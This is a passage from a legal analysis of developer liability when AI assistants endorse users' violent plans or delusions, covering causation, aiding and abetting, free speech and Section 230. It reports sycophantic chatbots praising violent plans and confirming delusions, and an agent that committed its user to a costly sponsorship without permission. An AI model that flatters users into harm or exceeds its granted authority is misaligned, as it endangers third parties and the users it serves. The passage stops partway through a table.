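There is an exception for asbestos, because nobody can tell which company's fibres started a tumour. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), a patient can succeed with expert evidence that exposure to a defendant's asbestos contributed substantially to the risk of developing cancer. At present, this is a weak analogy for a victim who argues that nobody can tell which of several thousand replies, or which of three assistants, led a user to violence. Scientists have long established that asbestos causes these cancers, so the only doubt is whose asbestos it was. In an assistant case, the doubt is whether any assistant caused the attack.

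Courts also make an exception when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire satisfies the ordinary test, because the house would have burned without it, so section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats both as causes. If the man had consulted two assistants and either one's praise would have been enough to make him act, neither developer could deny causation by arguing that he would have acted on the other assistant's praise anyway.

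The exception helps the victim less against the claim that the illness alone would have caused the attack. The victim would have to show that the endorsement was also enough by itself, which it rarely is, because few healthy people would run a neighbour off the road because software called the idea brave. An endorsement usually acts in combination with the illness, so the ordinary test applies.

### What a chat log can add

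The one-in-three figure describes users in general, and a log may show that a particular user was different. In one version of the hypothetical, the man writes that he has been thinking about forcing the car off the road and wonders whether he is losing his mind. The assistant tells him the plan is understandable and brave, and he replies that this settles it and he will do it tomorrow. In another version, he announces that he has decided and asks nothing. The assistant gives the same endorsement, but he logs off before reading it. Only the first log gives jurors good reason to think that the endorsement affected what he did.

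Suppose the chance of causation before such evidence is one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. If a message like "that settles it" is four times as common among users whom the endorsement tipped into acting as among those who would have acted anyway, such a message raises the odds to 4 to 2. That is a two-in-three chance, which is enough to win. Jurors would have to estimate the fourfold figure from common sense, but they make similar estimates whenever they decide what a person would otherwise have done.

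Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts treat the interaction log as the main evidence when people and AI systems jointly cause harm, because it can show where a sequence of exchanges went wrong. This is a good proposal for endorsement cases, because a log shows what the assistant wrote, when, and what the user wrote next. It can also show whether the user had mentioned the plan before the assistant first sided with him. Bar cases rarely have comparable evidence. Nobody could establish, for example, whether Ruiz had drunk from the can between his legs.

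Engineers can rerun the conversation with a better-behaved model, but they cannot find out how the user would have responded to it. The order of messages does not settle who influenced whom, since a worsening illness could explain the changes in both his messages and the assistant's. The log also omits what he read elsewhere, what his brother told him on the phone and whether he had stopped taking his medication. Investigators would need to look into those things, as in any other case.

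Some of what a log contains is hard to interpret. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes a 90-page complaint that details the shooter's conversations. Many people who write violent stories never hurt anyone. A story could have been a rehearsal or a substitute for acting, and it may not be possible to tell which from the text alone. A change in how she described her intentions after receiving the story would be more useful evidence.

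The developer also controls the log. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province, according to Weichel. A bar in a similar dispute controls little more than receipts and perhaps a camera recording. A court can order the developer to produce the log once a case has begun, but a victim may have to decide whether to sue before she sees the best evidence of whether she can win.

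### Illness, refusals and other assistants

Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* reports that OpenAI, sued over Adam Raine's suicide, denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company pointed to his pre-existing risk factors and said ChatGPT had prompted him more than 100 times to seek crisis help. Developers will probably make both arguments in cases where a user harms someone else.

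The user's earlier illness is a defence only if it would have led to the attack without the endorsement. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a careless defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm cannot avoid responsibility merely because "some other person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor. Illness is such a condition, and it may even explain why the endorsement had any effect, much as a customer's addiction explains why he accepted a tenth drink. An earlier intention to attack helps the developer more, particularly if the user had told someone else about it or started preparing before the assistant first agreed with him. But a person can intend something for years without doing it, and the endorsement may have determined when or whether he acted.

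OpenAI counted more than 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge logs, and they can support either side. A user who persisted through all of them may have been too determined for any reply to affect her. She may also have kept asking because approval mattered to her, and sometimes received it. The total does not show which explanation is right. It would help to know what ChatGPT refused, because declining to give a user technical information does not cancel an earlier statement that her anger is justified. Bot Mutiny relays TechCrunch's observation that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny the conduct alleged.

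Timing may be OpenAI's better argument. OpenAI says the shooter had largely stopped using ChatGPT after the autumn 2025 updates, well before the attack. If the worst replies came before the updates, her resolve could have faded, or grown for other reasons, in the months that followed. A bar would not be liable if a customer crashed three months after drinking there, because the alcohol would have worn off overnight. A belief can last much longer, but the plaintiffs would have to show that hers lasted until the attack.

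Developers can also argue that a user denied approval by one assistant would have obtained it from another. The strength of this argument depends on how many users would switch and how often they would then get an endorsement. Suppose that 60 per cent of challenged users would try a second assistant, and that 40 per cent of those would get an endorsement there. Then 24 per cent of challenged users would still receive one. If the earlier figure of 2 attacks in 100 came from people who could not switch, allowing for switching raises it to 2.24, and the share of attacks due to the first assistant's endorsement falls from 33 to 25 per cent. This weakens the victim's case but does not defeat it. The models that Moore and colleagues tested differed greatly in how often they endorsed delusions, so a developer making this argument would need evidence about which assistant its user would have tried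 next.

A court might also reject the argument on principle. If every developer could excuse its endorsements by pointing to its competitors' assistants, all of them could endorse violent plans and none would be liable. Judges usually hold the person who did the harm responsible, even if someone else was ready to do the same.

Substitution is a stronger defence to the complaint that a company should have closed an account, because closing it does not change the user's mind. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's case illustrates this but only partly helps OpenAI. Bond reports that she opened a second ChatGPT account after losing her first. Her return to ChatGPT, when she could have used a competitor's assistant, suggests that she did not regard the products as interchangeable. Months later she wrote that she would use another model. If she did, that company's logs may matter as much as OpenAI's.

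### When the user's crime ends the developer's liability

A victim who proves cause in fact can still lose on proximate cause. Courts no longer treat the customer's drinking as the sole cause of a drunk-driving crash, but they are much more willing to treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause.

Under the traditional rule, in section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a later crime relieves a careless defendant of liability even if the carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless the defendant realised or should have realised that someone might use it to commit such a crime. The Texas Supreme Court applied this approach in *Phan Son Van v. Pena* (1999), where a store had allegedly sold beer to underage gang members, six of whom later attacked and murdered two girls who came upon the group by chance. The court assumed that the sale was careless but still ruled for the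 store. It held that the ban on selling alcohol to minors exists mainly to prevent harms such as drunk driving, that these murders were a different kind of harm, and that nothing at the time of the sale had suggested such a crime. One witness called the group drunk and "out of control", but was describing its behaviour some time after the sale.

The Texas Supreme Court relied partly on *Skipper v. United States*, a 1993 federal appeal about a drunk man who murdered his former girlfriend in a club for non-commissioned officers. The trial judge had found that the murder probably would not have happened if he had been less drunk. The appeal court held that this made no difference, because even if alcohol was a cause in fact, a premeditated murder was not the general kind of injury to expect from serving it. A victim suing a developer could therefore use chat logs to prove that the harm probably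 would not have happened without the assistant's encouragement, and still lose.

She needs the exception in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 449 Tortious or Criminal Acts*, which covers crimes "the Probability of Which Makes Actor's Conduct Negligent". If the defendant's conduct is careless because of the danger that someone will commit a crime, the crime does not excuse him. A security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked cannot blame the burglar, because keeping burglars out was the reason for locking it. The *Restatement (Third)* reaches the same result without a special rule for crimes. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and section 34 applies that limit when another person's independent act also caused the harm.

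This exception matters more for endorsement than for alcohol. Serving a drunk man is careless mainly because he may drive or fall, so a court can plausibly say that a murder lies outside the risk. Praising a man's plan to force a car off the road as brave is careless almost entirely because he may carry it out. A developer that called his crime a superseding cause would be trying to escape liability by pointing to the act it was careless to encourage. The neighbour's injuries clearly fall within the risk that made the reply careless, and so do the cyclist's, since a car leaving the road endangers anyone nearby.

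The exception helps less if the assistant only agreed with a false belief. In the Adams case, OpenAI could argue that confirming delusions is careless because it makes the user more ill, and that killing someone else is a different kind of harm. Adams's estate would answer that confirming a man's belief that his mother tried to poison him endangers his mother in particular. The estate has the better argument if it can prove that the assistant confirmed this belief.

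Judges may still hesitate to find proximate cause, because the user chose to commit his crime, while a drunk driver usually doesn't choose to crash. The older *Restatement* considers, among other factors, how serious the later wrong was and whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant created. If the log shows that the endorsement strengthened the man's resolve, his crime was not independent of it, so good evidence on cause in fact will also help on proximate cause.

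The burden of proof can also matter. In Texas, once a defendant shows that a crime was extraordinary, the victim must produce evidence that it was foreseeable. In California, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that a criminal act followed its own conduct and that it could not reasonably have foreseen that type of act. A developer would find that very difficult if the user had described his plan before the assistant praised it. The gang members in Texas showed no sign of their crime until after they had left the store, whereas an assistant may keep replying long after a user shows signs of planning one.

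### California's AB 316

California has also removed one argument about causation. Under AB 316, passed in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, as Yao explains. Without this law, a developer might have argued that no employee wrote, chose or expected the words "understandable and brave", so the model's output was an independent event for which nobody was responsible. That argument would have had some appeal, because a model can generate harmful text even if its training data contained nothing like it (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*).

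The law matters most when an AI system does the damage itself. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. No human decision came between the agent's message and the commitment, so the obvious excuse is that the system acted autonomously.

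In an endorsement case, a human decision comes between the assistant's reply and the injury. The developer can still argue under AB 316 that the user would have attacked anyway, that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that the user's choice to commit a crime was a superseding cause, because these arguments concern the user's autonomy rather than the system's. The law also does not create a duty of care, and the victim must still prove causation. The Adams estate may be unable to use AB 316 because Adams died in August 2025, the statute took effect in January 2026, and courts usually presume that new statutes do not govern earlier events.

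## When the wrong consists of words: aiding and abetting, free speech and Section 230

The rules on duty, foreseeability and causation work in much the same way whether the defendant supplied alcohol or words. But an assistant can approve of the harmful act itself, whereas a bartender who pours a tenth whisky expresses no view about what the customer does next. If a bartender told a customer to go and hit someone, the victim could sue over that remark even if the customer had drunk no alcohol.

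Because the wrong consists of words, victims can claim aiding and abetting, which seldom fits an ordinary drunk-driving case. Developers also have two defences that no bar has: the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

### Encouragement as a way of taking part

Under section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person is liable for someone else's wrong if he knows that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person "substantial assistance or encouragement". The official comment treats encouragement as moral support that has the same legal effect as physical help. In *Rael v. Cadena*, a 1979 New Mexico case, a man who shouted at an attacker to hit the victim harder was liable for the beating, although he never touched anyone.

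The leading decision is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a burglar, and did the paperwork for his sales of stolen goods. In 1980 Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who came home and found him there. Hamilton said she had known nothing about the burglaries, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a judgment of about $5.7 million against her. The court held her liable because she was generally aware of her part in an illegal activity and knowingly gave it substantial help. She did not have to know about the killing, because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

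The judges used six factors to decide whether help was substantial. The table applies them to Hamilton and to the neighbour hypothetical.

| Factor | Hamilton | The assistant in the neighbour hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglaries that needed someone to turn goods into money | A planned attack by a man who may have wanted approval |
| Amount of help | Little for each burglary, a lot for the business | A few sentences of praise |
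| Presence | Absent from the burglaries | Absent from the road, but in conversation with him beforehand |
| Relationship | His partner | A product he had confided in for three weeks |
| State of mind | She knew, and wanted the business to succeed | No employee had read the conversation |
| Duration | Five years | Three weeks of agreement, with less time spent on the plan |

The obvious difficulty for the victims is proving the developer's state of mind. Jurors could infer what Hamilton knew from five years of living with a man who went out most evenings and came back with stolen silver. No one at the developer is in a comparable position.

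### Three Supreme Court decisions

The US Supreme Court has since made aiding and abetting harder to prove against companies that serve the public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms and had done too little to remove it. All nine justices rejected the claim. They read *Halberstam* as requiring conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had treated the group much like any other user. The relatives had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms.

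An assistant's endorsement is much more closely connected to the crime. The assistant generates its reply for one person, about his own plan, so it is harder to call that passive. But the developer can fairly say that it trained the model the same way for everyone and did not consciously take part in this man's attack.

Two years later, Mexico lost a similar case alleging that American gunmakers supplied dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus (2025), a person who aids a crime must take an affirmative step to further it and intend to make it easier. The Court adopted Judge Learned Hand's description of someone who takes part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Aiding also usually requires a wrongful act rather than a failure to act, so the gunmakers' alleged failure to prevent illegal sales was not enough.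 *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that companies have little reason to reduce the harm a profitable activity causes to outsiders. That is a good argument for some form of liability, but not obviously for treating a careless supplier as an accomplice.

Suppliers can still become accomplices. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted *Twitter* with an older case about a mail-order pharmacy. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical physician bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, he was buying at least 300 times the usual amount. The pharmacy offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and continued after warnings from law enforcement. The closest parallel in the suits against developers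 is Doe's allegation that an OpenAI employee restored her stalker's account after it was flagged, though reopening an account falls well short of pressing a customer to buy more.

In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who copied songs illegally. Cox had detailed warnings about individual customers. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion recounts that it received 163,148 notices in about two years identifying the internet addresses involved, and that jurors awarded the music companies $1 billion. The justices reversed because Cox had neither induced the copying nor provided a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test under which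 knowledge plus a material contribution was enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting liability for providers that intend to help, as the American Law Institute notes.

*Cox* concerns copyright, and the two earlier decisions interpret federal statutes, so none of them binds a state court applying its own tort law. They are still persuasive authority, and they weaken any claim that a developer became an accomplice merely by continuing to serve a user it had flagged. *Cox* is less helpful to a developer whose assistant praised the crime, because an internet provider carries its customers' data and does not write replies encouraging them.

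Under dram shop law, by contrast, a bar can be liable for continuing to serve a customer even though it never wanted a crash. A victim who wants to use the alcohol cases should therefore rely mainly on negligence, because an accomplice claim invites the court to examine the developer's intent.

### Knowledge when no employee reads the conversation

Negligence can rest on what a company should have known, but aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to the staff who reviewed the shooter's first account, but they must still show what the staff knew about a later attack and how ChatGPT helped after the staff knew it. In the neighbour hypothetical, no employee knew anything about the man.

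Judge Seeborg, the federal judge who is also hearing the *Lyons* case against OpenAI, got round this problem in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Investors who lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram sued Meta, and on 24 March 2026 he let their aiding and abetting claim go forward. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) show that he applied California's version of the rule in section 876(b), which also covers "substantial assistance or encouragement".

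Meta argued that it did not know what the advertisements contained because software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg replied that Meta could not plead ignorance on the ground that "it tasked some software program with doing the first pass". He thought the advertisements were so absurd that jurors could infer Meta's actual knowledge if the advertisements had passed its review. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked its AI tool to create such an advertisement.

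That second point could matter a great deal to developers, because every user of an assistant types a request into an AI tool. If the request gives the company knowledge, the developer in the neighbour hypothetical knew about the plan as soon as the man described it. The law professor Eric Goldman objects that Seeborg dealt superficially with the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) notes that software now does a lot of screening with no person involved, and argues that courts should think carefully before calling this wilful blindness.

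Goldman's argument is stronger. Accomplices are liable because they knowingly joined in someone else's wrong. If every message that a model processes counts as the company's knowledge, a developer with hundreds of millions of users knows about every crime any of them describes, and the knowledge requirement no longer separates accomplices from anyone else. Seeborg's reasoning works better in negligence, where a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have relied on the software. *Bouck* is also weak authority, since Seeborg later dismissed the case on other grounds.

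### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken the accomplice theory furthest. In April, his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) announced that prosecutors had reviewed the accused Florida State gunman's chat logs and would investigate whether OpenAI was criminally responsible. The announcement relies on a Florida statute that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. Newsday reported that he conceded at a news conference that ChatGPT is not a person, but said his office still had a duty to investigate.

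A prosecutor must therefore look for guilt among people at the company. Florida's standard jury instruction requires an accomplice to have consciously intended the crime to take place. The subpoenas seem to reflect this difficulty. They covered OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crime, from March 2024 to April 2026, and charts of its managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for handling threats, but they are unlikely to show that any of those people wanted a shooting.

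No charges appear to have followed by early December 2026. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the proposal includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. The proposal suggests that he may not be confident of convicting OpenAI under the current statute.

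Florida's civil suit, filed on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities" and is a public nuisance, according to News From The States. The state made a new filing in the suit in late September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

### Incitement, instructions and private advice

The First Amendment restricts awards of damages as well as criminal penalties. The usual test for speech that urges violence comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. A state may punish such speech only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

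Publishers have used this test to defeat suits over readers who hurt themselves. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old boy had died after reading a magazine article that described a dangerous sexual practice and warned readers not to try it. A jury awarded damages, but a federal appeals court overturned the award because the article did not incite anyone. Courthouse News reported that Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, relied on similar suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons.

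A developer would usually win if *Brandenburg* applied, because the victims would have to prove that it was trying to cause the attack. In the neighbour hypothetical, it plainly wasn't. The test's other requirements are easier to meet. The man attacked the next morning, which may be imminent enough, and praising a plan makes someone more likely to carry it out.

The victims' best answer is that *Brandenburg* protects advocating ideas, and that telling one man his plan to hurt a particular neighbour is brave contributes little to public debate. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) supports them. Paladin published a manual for contract killers, and a man who had used it murdered three people. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting, since helping someone commit a crime is not protected merely because the help consists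 of words. The judges noted that the book was written to address readers directly and reassure those who might hesitate.

However, Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The judges suggested that the First Amendment might require such intent, so that publishers would not be liable merely because they could foresee misuse. AI developers are unlikely to concede intent. *Rice* therefore helps victims who can prove it, but gives little support to those who can prove only carelessness.

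Negligence claims over words sometimes succeed. Doctors and lawyers can be held liable for careless advice, and courts seldom see a First Amendment problem in that. The radio station in *Weirum* also lost its free speech defence. California judges later distinguished that case when they rejected the suit over Osbourne's song, partly because the station urged its listeners on in real time, while the song was recorded years earlier. An assistant also answers in real time and, like a doctor but unlike a magazine, responds to one person about his own situation. But a doctor has agreed to look after the patient, and most of these cases protect the person who received the advice. A court would have to go further to allow a claim by the neighbour, who never saw the conversation.

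### Whether an assistant's output is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers an assistant's replies. In her *Garcia* ruling of 21 May 2025, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, as quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE, a free speech organisation that filed a brief supporting the company's attempt to appeal, calls her analysis cursory. The ruling let most of the mother's claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

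People on both sides have overstated the decision. The mother's lawyers said in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that chatbot outputs "are not protected speech". Conway decided only that the company had not yet persuaded her that they were. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Mondaq contrasts her scepticism with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 decision in which a Georgia state judge seemed to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Because *Garcia* settled, no appeal court will review her decision.

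The argument against protection is that a model has no intentions and expresses nothing. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway that models produce text by applying statistical methods to training data, and compared their output to works that no human created, which copyright law does not protect. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because people at the developer decide what sort of replies to reward, and because readers have their own interest in receiving the text. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports one lawyer's warning that without protection a government could order chatbots to produce only text that recognises two genders. Courts would very probably strike down such an order, and it is hard to see how they could do so if the output had no protection at all.

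The better view is that the First Amendment covers most of what assistants write but does not settle whether a developer can be liable for a particular reply. It also covers human speech, and people are still held liable for fraud, defamation and bad medical advice. On this view, courts would have to decide how much fault a victim must prove, which is a more useful question than whether software can speak.

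### Content and design in the Florida State case

The two sides in *Joshi* disagree about both the law and what ChatGPT wrote. According to The Washington Times (2026), the widow alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" the gunman's delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT gave factual responses, using information widely available online, and did not encourage anything illegal.

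OpenAI based its legal argument on that account. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's response that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

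If the logs contain only facts, OpenAI should win on the claims about content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable even though the book was allegedly wrong. Correct information seems to deserve at least as much protection. *Winter* helps OpenAI much less if the logs contain encouragement. Reason notes that Joshi's claims also include battery. That claim looks the weakest because battery ordinarily requires intent to cause the harmful contact.

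Plaintiffs try to avoid the speech defence by suing over the assistant's design instead of its words. Conway accepted a version of this argument in *Garcia*. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its defects, but not so far as they arose from its ideas and expressions. One test for telling these apart is whether the developer could have corrected the fault without changing any reply.

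| Alleged fault | What the developer would have to change | Strength of a free speech defence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions that a criminal later uses | The information it supplies | Strong |
| Praising a violent plan | What the assistant writes about that plan | Uncertain, and weaker if the developer knew of the plan |
| Rewarding agreement during training | How it scores answers | Moderate |
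| Letting a banned user open a new account | Its checks on accounts | Weak |
| Leaving flags unread | Its staffing | Weak |

Sycophancy is the hard case. A victim can argue that the defect isn't tied to any particular idea, because an over-agreeable model will agree with a user who thinks his neighbour is spying on him and with another who thinks her neighbour can be trusted. On her account, the fault lies in a scoring system that rewards approval whatever the subject. OpenAI can reply that the scoring system produced nothing harmful except words, and that a jury would be penalising the company for those words. Both descriptions are accurate. The victim's argument seems stronger where she can point to a particular decision, such as adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and weaker where her expert only lists things the assistant should not have written.

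### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helps create harmful content therefore loses the protection for that content.

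On the ordinary meaning of those words, an assistant's reply is the developer's own content. The man in the neighbour hypothetical supplied the plan, but the victims complain about the statement that the plan was brave, which the model generated. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect companies when their chatbots are the speakers. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in *Garcia*, and Fortune (2025) quotes a commentator who took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would work.

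The contrary argument is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to the user's request. Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the user as co-creators, and a commentator named Miers, who finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets round reasonable safeguards. Her point about blame is fair, but protection under Section 230 depends on who created the content, and two parties can create it together. Henderson and colleagues conclude that immunity depends heavily on technical design, and distinguish systems that only quote existing text from those that compose their own. A search tool that displays a stranger's post praising violence has a much better claim to protection than an assistant that writes the praise itself.

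*Bouck* is the most useful ruling so far. Meta's tool used AI to write variations on an advertiser's text. When a Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an advertisement about making 10 per cent a week, it added lines about no longer "living paycheck to paycheck". Meta said its tools were neutral and that the scammers supplied the offending content. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without the scammers' input, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which scammers had falsely presented the plaintiffs as endorsing investments. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted advertisements that the scammers created themselves. An endorsement by an assistant is closer to the language in *Bouck*, because the developer's own tool writes it.

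Seeborg may not have needed to treat the advertisements as Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue that he could have denied immunity because Meta contributed materially to the advertisements. The distinction affects what a victim must prove, because a company that contributed to someone else's wrong is liable only if it had the knowledge or intent that aiding and abetting requires, whereas a company that created the content may be liable directly.

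On 11 June Seeborg dismissed the investors' suit in *Bouck* because a federal statute bars state-law claims over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta had written the advertisements, but that argument turned their case into a securities claim. Goldman regards this as a familiar pattern. Victims of an assistant's user face a similar risk, because arguing that the replies are the developer's own words makes it easier for the developer to claim them as its own protected speech. A developer that makes this First Amendment claim can hardly argue under Section 230 that the replies are someone else's, although it can avoid the contradiction by relying instead on its users' right to receive them.

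According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, the plaintiffs in the Florida State litigation argue that Section 230 does not apply because ChatGPT talks with its users and reasons about their requests, and is not "a passive repository for information". They can also rely on a 2026 decision about product design. The highest court in Massachusetts unanimously allowed the state to sue Meta over features that allegedly exploit children's vulnerabilities, because the alleged harm came from Meta's own conduct. Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, criticises the judges for interpreting the statute afresh after more than a thousand decisions. Even so, the court's approach would help a victim who sues over how a developer trained its model.

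Section 230 is a stronger defense against complaints about what users wrote. OpenAI did not create the shooter's messages in the Tumbler Ridge case, but it did not publish them to anyone either, and a claim that it should have called the police does not obviously treat it as their publisher. The statute does not affect federal criminal law but can block state prosecutions, so OpenAI might raise it if Florida brought charges.

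Several members of Congress want to settle the matter by legislation. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would exclude generative AI from Section 230's protection. Another Senate bill, S. 2937, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. Representative Jimmy Patronis has proposed repealing Section 230, according to Particle News. None of these proposals appears to have become law, and Hawley's may prove unnecessary if courts decline to apply Section 230 to generative AI. Jonathan Blavin, who represented Character Technologies, and Andrew Nguyen have written that courts are growing more reluctant to do so at an early stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

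An August 2026 decision makes those early rulings more important. In *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in California, held that a company refused immunity under Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that services will have to go through long and costly suits before they can establish their immunity. If Judge Corley kept the Tumbler Ridge cases and rejected a Section 230 defence, OpenAI would probably have to hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before a higher court could review her decision.

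## What precautions would count as reasonable care

A developer that owes a duty of care and has no immunity can still win by showing that it took reasonable care. Negligence law does not require a company to prevent every attack by its users. Jurors decide whether a reasonable developer would have taken a precaution that this one did not take. Their decision depends mainly on how burdensome the precaution would have been and how much harm it would have prevented.

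### Weighing a precaution against the harm

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving a barge unattended is careless if the burden of the precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the burden of a precaution should be compared with the loss it would avoid. In the earlier example, the assistant approved of 500,000 violent plans a year, and one user in 1,000 carried his out. Suppose only one in 1,500 would do so if the assistant objected, and each attack causes $1,000,000 in losses. Training the assistant to object would then prevent about 167 attacks and $167 million in losses a year. If the training cost $20 million, a jury could find the developer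 careless for not doing it. If it cost $300 million a year, the formula would not require it.

Jurors rarely do such calculations, and nobody knows the real probabilities. The burden of taking precautions is easier to estimate, but it includes harms to users, such as lost privacy and less helpful answers, as well as the company's spending.

Product liability law uses a similar test for designs. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that a design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. In a negligence case the victim must prove these points herself, so she is much better off if the court accepts that an assistant is a product.

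In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, which shows that a safer design is feasible now. This doesn't prove that OpenAI could have built one in early 2025. Adams's estate would have a stronger argument if it found a model that was available at that time and agreed with users less.

Following common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug companies supplied radios.

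### How certain a developer must be before it acts

A developer can respond to a violent plan in ways that range from withholding praise to calling the police. Let p be the chance that the user will attack, e the share of attacks that a response prevents, L the loss from an attack and c the cost to a harmless user of being treated as dangerous. The response is worthwhile if

p × e × L > (1 − p) × c.

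The table applies this to an attack that would cost $1,000,000. All the costs and effects are invented.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of attacks prevented | Lowest chance of attack that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
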